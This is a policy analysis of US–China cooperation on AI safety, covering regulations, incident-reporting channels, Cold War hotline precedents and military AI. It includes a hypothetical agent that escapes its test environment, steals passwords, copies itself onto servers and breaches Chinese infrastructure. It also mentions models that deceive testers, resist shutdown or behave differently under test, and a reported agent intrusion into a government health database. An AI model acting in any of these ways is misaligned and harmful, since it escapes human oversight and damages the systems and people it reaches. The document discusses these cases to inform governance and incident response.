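China does have binding AI rules, but they mostly deal with other harms. Since 2023, companies have had to assess and register chatbots that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, directing the state to improve risk monitoring and safety evaluation, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. A regulation on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. It applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and bans AI partners for minors (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026).

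Courts are also starting to decide who is liable when AI causes harm. China's Supreme People's Court has said that the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, providers of more autonomous systems must take more care. None of these rules appears to require a developer to check whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

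That could change, because some of the same people write both the voluntary and the official texts. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new TC260 working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for work on frontier risks and on recognising other countries' evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China.

### What the United States can bring to a negotiation

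American negotiators can offer knowledge of AI evaluation and safety. CAISI has evaluated both American and Chinese models, and American companies have published more about their safety methods than most of their rivals. The June order also gives the administration a policy of its own to discuss.

US negotiators cannot promise that every American developer will test its models or delay a dangerous one. California can compel companies to report incidents, but it cannot make an agreement with China. The president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

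*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that this matters little at first. It proposes that technical experts exchange methods regularly and that each government adopt safeguards for its own reasons rather than as a concession. This approach would work for exchanging methods, but it would be weaker support for a promise of restraint, because Chinese officials could reasonably ask what would stop an American company from ignoring the promise. Washington did stop two Anthropic models in June, but it did so through a sudden export order, which is a poor basis for routine safety policy.

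According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), Congress had three major AI proposals before it at the start of that month, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
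- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give American negotiators more to offer. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, they could commit the government to refusing approval for models that failed a particular test. But the administration has rejected mandatory licensing, and Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

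### How much do American and Chinese documents overlap?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

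The paper found strong overlap on two risks: that AI systems will be unreliable and that users won't be told enough about the AI they use. Both countries also wanted to consult companies and experts and to use AI to improve safety. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cyber security, bias, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and risk assessments.

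The strongest agreement was on everyday problems rather than catastrophic ones. Chinese documents mentioned biological and chemical weapons less often than American ones. TC260 mentioned these weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft. The research also found only limited Chinese concern about AI's powers of persuasion, and less discussion of models that evade human control.

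The study is careful but dated. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and drew many of the American passages from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. China has also narrowed the gap on loss of control considerably, as the 2026 version of TC260's framework shows. The ratings are approximate because the researchers sorted the passages by their own judgement, without a statistical check for consistency.

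The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, makes a stronger claim in *The Essential Convergence*, a report it launched in Geneva in July 2026. According to the GCSP article, the report argues that governments with very different political systems are converging on four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that operators cannot reliably control. The group also sees agreement on practical measures: paying special attention to very capable models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, having developers test them before release, and requiring reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours.

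The list of dangers is well supported, apart from mass manipulation, which California's law leaves out. The evidence for agreement on measures is much weaker, because it combines laws with voluntary frameworks, unfinished bills and the policy of one Emirati company, G42. The proposed computing range also has problems. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the range's lower limit, and TC260's September framework grades risk by setting, intelligence and scale of use rather than by computing power. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model may fall below the range. The group recognises this and wants governments to review the range regularly.

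### When the same words mean different things

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as technical failures. TC260's framework treats a model that produces illegal information as unsafe, and in China illegal information can include political speech. The framework also lists foreign export controls among the risks to the AI supply chain. An American official could agree with its passages on deceptive models but would be unlikely to accept that U.S. chip policy is a safety risk.

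A benchmark from CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, originally put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. A tester who takes that approach checks whether the model produces forbidden text. American evaluators are more likely to check whether the model helps someone build a chemical weapon more than an internet search would. A model could pass the first test by refusing obvious questions but fail the second by helping with a series of innocent-looking steps.

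Agreement on loss of control is also hard to interpret. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* identified Xi's July speech in Shanghai as his first known reference to loss of control, but were unsure what he meant. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), while some American researchers think it could kill everyone. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears in Western texts, including SB 53, the EU code and a Senate bill, but that policymakers do not agree on what it means.

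These differences make a bare list of shared risks less useful than it looks, but the agreement still has substance. TC260 gives specific examples of models that deceive their testers, and an American laboratory could reproduce them.

### What developers and testers actually do

Chinese institutes now test for many of the same dangers as Western ones. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested frontier models in seven risk areas (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyber offence, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an update under the same title in February 2026.

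Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In August 2026, Concordia reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*). The platform is good evidence that Chinese specialists share Western concerns, because it measures the same risks.

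It is weaker evidence about Chinese developers. A November 2025 comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed safety frameworks for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Analysts who visited Shanghai in July 2026 reported that Chinese laboratories still treat safety largely as complying with regulators, who care more about content than about catastrophic misuse (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

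Z.ai went further in November 2026, when it and Concordia AI published guidance on the risks of open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidance points out that many safeguards in the Shanghai–Concordia framework do not work for models that anyone can download. It therefore recommends setting stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models and testing what a skilled attacker could get out of a model after retraining it.

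Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 followed part of this advice. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered it online, and published the weights only after further evaluation. It says its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), so early access probably helped defenders. The staged release gave them time, but once the weights were published, anyone could use the model for attacks like the ones on Firefox.

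American and European companies also fall short of their own governments' texts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last, although the EU has the most developed rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' frameworks cover similar risks but differ on thresholds, how often to test and whether a developer should pause work or delete a dangerous model.

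Governments are no better prepared to share what they learn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, with British and French experts among its authors, assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What can rivals share without helping each other too much?

Safety research often has other uses. Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to give harmful answers, but also makes it a better product. A government that shares such a technique may strengthen its rival's industry. A government may also reveal its own weaknesses, for example by explaining how an AI-assisted attack could shut down its power grid.

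Some safety knowledge is still worth giving away. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and American officials could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example to introduce a way of judging cooperation on AI. They ask whether it would:

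- advance AI capabilities worldwide;
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead;
- expose other sensitive information;
- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these questions to four kinds of work and judge two of them easier: research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and writing common protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents or protecting model weights. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. For instance, a shared standard could require companies to guard their weights against theft without describing any company's defences. The main danger is that governments may push for rules that favour their own companies.

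Infrastructure is harder to share safely. Researchers could use a joint computing cluster to study safety, but a participant could also use it to train a dangerous model. Simple testing software carries less risk, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its own.

The paper also puts evaluations in the harder group, which complicates Washington and Beijing's plan to exchange testing practices. Suppose American scientists have a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. They could safely explain the general method, which is to compare novices who use the model with novices who do not. The list of questions is more sensitive, because it shows which steps experts consider hardest. The prompts that drew the best answers from the model are more sensitive still, because a rival could use them to get more out of its own systems. A test of hacking ability can also expose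 weaknesses in real networks.

MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless want the two governments to share testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The two positions are compatible if officials share general methods and keep the dangerous details secret. The governments could also work together on tests for false or biased answers, which carry little military risk, and on detecting models that behave differently when they recognize a test. TC260 and the UN's scientific panel both describe this last problem, and solving it would make every country's tests more reliable.

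Safeguards for open-weight models are another good candidate for sharing, since companies in both countries release such models. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which developers removed hazardous material from the training data. The resulting models were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes and did just as well on unrelated tasks. The two countries could compare how well this filtering works without exchanging lists of the material they remove, since those lists would be a guide to dangerous knowledge.

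Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on expert judgement rather than experiments. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. A common definition of an AI incident is probably both safe and useful. The blocs could agree on one without sharing secrets, and officials could use it to decide whether an incident, such as an agent entering a foreign government's database, is serious enough to report.

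## What have US–China talks on AI produced?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. To use the channel, they will need a shared definition of an AI incident. They have not published one or said who will staff the channel. These results are limited, but an earlier attempt in 2024 achieved less.

### One day in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Although the Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, its leader was a diplomat, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

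The delegations came to discuss different problems. The Americans wanted to talk about the safety of advanced systems and raised what they called Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the UN should lead on global governance. The two governments issued separate accounts and did not announce a second meeting.

Chip controls were probably the main reason the talks stalled. Washington treated them as a matter of national security and would not bargain over them, so Chinese officials had little to gain from coming back. The timing also hurt, because an American election was six months away and a promise from Biden's officials might not have outlasted his presidency. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks never resumed.

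### Trade officials take over

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit mostly covers deals for American workers, farmers and industry, but it also records that the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. The AI talks grew out of this wider improvement in relations, and economic officials ran them.

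Beijing was cautious about the talks in public. When a reporter asked on 7 September about rumours of AI talks within weeks, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in contact on the subject (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in the United States for the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said they had held the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). This does not conflict with the Geneva meeting, which belonged to a different process. Bessent focused on creating the incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

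Putting AI into the trade talks helps because Bessent and He, unlike the officials in Geneva, meet often, report to their leaders and have already struck several bargains. But the same round also dealt with tariffs and the trade truce, so a dispute over soybeans could delay a discussion of runaway AI agents. Neither the Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests AI models, so both will need expertise from bodies that do.

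### The Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's public statements about AI rules that week.

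The White House announced the results on 25 September in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council published its version the next day. Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

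| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | Uses "AI", with no mention of a choice |
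| Expected agenda | Testing before release, human judgement, incident alerts | Risks and benefits in general |
| Place in global governance | The US opposes global rules | The UN should be the main channel |
| AI at the Shenzhen meeting in November | Leaders agreed to keep humans in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control |

The sentences that set up the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so the negotiators evidently agreed on a text. It seems odder that the two sides used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reported, but the State Council did not use it in the matching passage. This probably matters little as long as both governments mean AI in general, but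 it could matter if they ever define an incident, because "super intelligence" might suggest to an outsider that only the most advanced systems count. The agreement would then cover a fairly ordinary model that shut down a hospital's computers in one language but not in the other.

The agenda is a larger gap, because everything known about it comes from Bessent. Besides an exchange on testing, he expects one on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials have neither contradicted him nor promised any of it. On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through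 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear what the talks have produced. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the first Chinese report of the agreement, referred to a "next round" in November, which implies that Beijing counted the September trade consultations as the first. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Beijing Daily reported that she told the reporter to ask the responsible department. By 17 November neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

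Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, for about an hour. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi asked for stronger communication on AI safety risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention a session of the dialogue, the incident channel or a military pledge. According to Reuters, Bessent described the military pledge on American television the next day and called it one of the trip's main achievements, but he is not reported to have mentioned a session.

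Officials may have met privately. The two governments could also count the presidents' hour together in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since the White House committed only to an "exchange" by November. That would make the arrangement less useful, because two presidents with Taiwan, Iran and tariffs to discuss cannot compare ways of testing a model.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two leaders expect to meet for the fourth time this year. By the summer, American planners had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the event partly as a backdrop for Trump and Xi, according to sources quoted in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. That leaves time for AI, but the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, will also take up time. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects the leaders to prefer easier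 subjects such as farm trade, which can show results and build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva process did not continue after the US presidency changed hands.

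### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. No procedure is public, but a warning on any such channel has to go through roughly the same steps.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that can write code and find software flaws. On a Friday night the agent escapes from its test environment, steals passwords and copies itself onto rented servers in Virginia. By morning it has reached a logistics company in Shanghai and a supplier to the power grid in Guangdong.

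1. Detection. The company notices on Saturday that the agent is using computers nobody assigned to it. Engineers in Guangdong see an intrusion from American addresses at about the same time. China's cyberspace regulator requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within about an hour, so officials in Beijing may learn of the attack before anyone in Washington knows what caused it. To them it looks like espionage or preparation for sabotage.

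2. Decision to notify. The company has to tell the federal government before the federal government can tell Beijing. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical incidents, and those reports go to a state office. Anthropic promised in June to tell federal officials quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, but that covers one company. Somebody in Washington must then decide whether to admit to a rival that an American product is loose in its power industry. Intelligence officials and the company's lawyers would probably both advise waiting.

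3. Message. A useful warning would give the time of the escape, the addresses and file signatures that identify the agent, its original task, and whether the company can still control any of the copies. It would also ask for something specific, such as disconnecting certain machines. It would not need to include the model's weights or explain how the company trained it.

4. Reply. A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt, and Chinese engineers search for the signatures. Even a reply that says only "received, checking" has some value, since it tells Washington that a person with access to decision-makers has read the warning.

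5. Follow-up. Each government shuts down the copies on its own territory and tells the other how many it found. They keep exchanging updates until no new copies appear. Some weeks later the Americans explain what went wrong and what the company has changed.

The hypothetical case would most likely fail at the second or third step. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt the message, because an intelligence agency caught inside a power company's systems might also say that its software had escaped by accident. The Americans could make their account more believable by listing every machine they know the agent has entered, including ones the Chinese have not found, which a spy would not normally reveal. The list would still not be proof, since a spying operation could give up some of its access to protect the rest.

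EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who will staff the line, which incidents either side must report or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted the same uncertainty about incidents and notifications in September, so nearly two months had passed without visible progress on either.

The threshold for reporting incidents is the hardest to settle. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database during what OpenAI said was an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the two governments report only incidents that cause serious damage, they would leave out an event like this. Reporting every unauthorised entry by an AI agent would include it, but might also include hundreds of trivial ones, and the officers on duty would stop taking the alerts seriously.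 A sensible middle course would be to report any agent that has entered the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure and any agent its operator can no longer stop, whatever the damage so far.

The delay also matters. Australia's prime minister disclosed the June intrusion in September. His government may have known earlier, but a warning that took even a tenth as long would be useless against an agent that can copy itself overnight.

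Bessent's description also omits some incidents involving open-weight models. A criminal in a third country could retrain a downloaded Chinese model and use it to attack American banks. The model would be Chinese in one sense, but its developer could not see what the criminal was doing and might learn of the attack from the news. American officials would know first, and they would want Beijing to get them technical help from the developer. The channel should therefore carry requests for assistance as well as each country's reports of incidents involving its own models, and nothing in the September texts rules that out.

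### What the line to Moscow did

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. An annex specified the cable route, the teleprinters and how each side would encode its messages. The line carried text rather than speech, so translators worked from exact words and leaders had time to think before answering. Operators sent test messages around the clock to make sure it worked.

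The hotline's first serious use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships in the area and might otherwise have wondered why American warplanes were heading towards the fighting. An AI incident channel has much the same purpose, which is to let one government explain an ambiguous event before the other has to guess.

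Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, but in an AI incident a president may not know what a company's agent is doing, and the company may not know either. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also points to the Cold War contacts as a model. According to EconoTimes's summary, however, he warns that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, either side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

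The US–China line also compares poorly on speed. The Moscow hotline was operating 71 days after the memorandum, and 71 days after the end of Xi's visit is 5 December 2026. A secure line between two capitals is much easier to build now than it was in 1963, so the equipment is unlikely to be the cause of the delay.

A line also fails if one side refuses to answer it. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington sees it as most useful when relations are worst. Unless the two governments agree to always answer the AI channel, it may go unanswered in the crises it is meant for.

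A government can also deliver a message without changing what the other government does. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended one of their nuclear-risk communication links to cover cyber incidents. President Barack Obama's administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the warning and denied responsibility.

### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

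A closer precedent is the promise that Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015. Each said that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. This ruled out stealing a turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer, for example, but not ordinary espionage such as copying an American agency's personnel files.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Their active intrusions fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but most of the fall came before the agreement. FireEye dated the decline to the middle of 2014, over a year before the two presidents met, and linked it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers in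 May 2014, and Obama's officials were preparing sanctions as the 2015 summit approached. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, and it thought some groups had become more careful.

The agreement probably confirmed a change that was already under way and made it harder to reverse. It did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with helping a hacking group that had broken into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The tariff war had started that summer, which left China with less goodwill to protect.

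In some ways the 2015 agreement was better prepared than the 2026 one. It named the ministries that would take part in a dialogue on cybercrime, set two meetings a year and included a hotline for problems with requests. It also banned a fairly specific activity, and private security companies could report whether that activity continued. Nobody could check the AI channel in the same way, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a government had nothing to report or kept quiet. But the AI channel requires much less of governments, because warning a rival about a runaway agent protects the government giving the warning from retaliation, while ending the theft of designs meant giving up something a government wanted.

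### What unofficial talks contributed

While official talks lapsed, experts from the two countries kept meeting in unofficial talks called Track II dialogues. The participants, who often include former officials, can try out ideas without committing a government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. Its participants compiled a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because a single Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security".

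Scientists have held a parallel series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI development. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others covered deception, cyberattacks and help with building weapons of mass destruction. An official writing a list of reportable incidents could take much of it from these red lines, and the agent in the hypothetical case would have crossed at least two of them.

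It is harder to say whether these meetings changed policy. China's latest voluntary safety framework describes models deceiving their testers and resisting shutdown, which the scientists had described in similar terms two years earlier. The meetings may have influenced the framework, but so may the laboratory results and accidents that came in between. Chinese participants usually need at least tacit official approval, so what they discuss is a good guide to what Beijing will discuss, though it reveals little about what Beijing refuses to discuss. The clearest contribution of Track II is that it supplies most of the people a government turns to when it suddenly needs experts who have met their counterparts, as both governments did this September.

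### How to continue, and whether to

Advisers disagree about what the two governments should do next. MacCarthy and Schonander want to begin with a modest exchange of test methods between technical experts. Kyle Chan of Brookings has similarly said, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder progress. Engineers could start such exchanges next month and would learn something useful whether or not diplomats made progress.

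The Asia Society recommends building the bureaucracy first. In practice that would mean an office in each capital with a named head, a list of agencies to consult and the authority to send a message at night. The official in the hypothetical case, who had to decide on Saturday whether to call Beijing, lacked this kind of support, and an exchange of test methods would not have helped. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, emphasizes regular contact. The Geneva meeting supports its case, since a single meeting with no date for the next one is easy to abandon.

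These proposals compete mainly for the time of a small number of specialists. The bureaucracy should probably come first, because the incident channel is the only thing both governments have already promised, and an office's permanent staff would have reason to keep the other contacts going. The office could begin with an exercise in which American and Chinese officers send each other a warning about an invented incident, time the reply and see which questions neither side can answer.

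Sceptics doubt that the talks are worth having. They argue that China is some months behind and short of advanced chips, so anything that makes Washington hesitate gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Trump and Chinese state-backed media have made contradictory claims about which country gains from caution. Trump has called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media described Dario Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States.

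The record so far does not support the charge that talks buy China time. Washington tightened its chip controls on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Beijing hoped a dialogue would soften the controls, it has been disappointed, which may partly explain why Chinese officials say so little about the dialogue.

The worry about leaking knowledge is more serious, though it applies less to incident warnings than to detailed tests of dangerous abilities. A warning would still reveal what an American agent can break into and which safeguards failed, and Chinese engineers would certainly study it. The American government would have to accept that loss of secrecy with every genuine alert. In the Guangdong case the loss would be small, because the agent would already be running on Chinese machines.

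## Can the blocs agree on limits to military AI?

American and Chinese presidents have twice endorsed human control over some military decisions, first in November 2024 and again, according to the United States, in November 2026. Their talks on AI have produced no other statement as plain. But in wider negotiations, the United States now votes against most texts on military AI, usually alongside Russia. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

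Governments dislike discussing military AI in detail because describing how a navy's targeting software works would show an enemy how to fool it. The UN's Global Dialogue, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention all exclude military uses.

A general promise is much easier to agree on. Neither president wants a machine to start a war, and promising to leave that decision to humans wouldn't require either country to reveal secrets or give up weapons. Both countries also fear fighting by accident. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who takes part in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that "mutual anxiety" about AI and security seems to unite them more than anything else, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He thinks the two sides talk out of mutual interest, without trusting each other.

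### How two machines could start a fight

Suppose an American drone boat is patrolling near a reef in the South China Sea that China guards with armed drones. The boat's software jams any radar that locks on to it. The Chinese software treats jamming as the start of an attack and sends two drones towards the boat. The boat is programmed to defend itself against anything approaching at high speed, so it shoots them down. The Chinese system fires a missile, and other American drones fire back. All this could take less than a minute, with each system following rules that sensible officers approved and nobody in either capital choosing to fight.

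Simple commercial software has already fallen into this kind of loop. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in. Commanders near the reef would have seconds to notice such a loop, rather than the days the sellers had.

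The military evidence is thinner. In a war game that the RAND Corporation described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, but that was a single game. Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier, at least when a person has time to decide. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

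### What the presidents agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published accounts of the meeting that include these points. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar nuclear commitments in 2022, so only China's was new.

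The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that inform it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably caused it. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could issue such a warning and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the final order.

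The 2026 understanding is broader but much less certain, because it rests on a television interview Scott Bessent gave the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

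The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Xinhua reports Xi's call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which, taken literally, would include weapons. But it does not mention military use, and it presents the call as Xi's own view rather than a joint position. Beijing may have accepted the military pledge privately, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a specific commitment.

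Neither government has published a text, so several of Bessent's terms have no agreed meaning:

- "Major" surely includes bombing an airfield, but it may not include jamming a radar, which is how the fight near the reef began.
- "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that a general approved the whole day's operations that morning.
- "Launched" may cover only the beginning. A person could launch a swarm of drones that then chooses its own targets for two days.
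- "Military" may leave out a cyberattack by an intelligence agency, even one that shuts down an air defence network.

### Declarations and summits

The United States once led the effort to write rules for military AI. In February 2023 it launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will keep military AI within international law and under a responsible chain of command, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

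The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM after "responsible AI in the military domain". The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call for responsible use and national strategies. Both the United States and China endorsed it. The organisers did not invite Russia. The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more specific "blueprint", which calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

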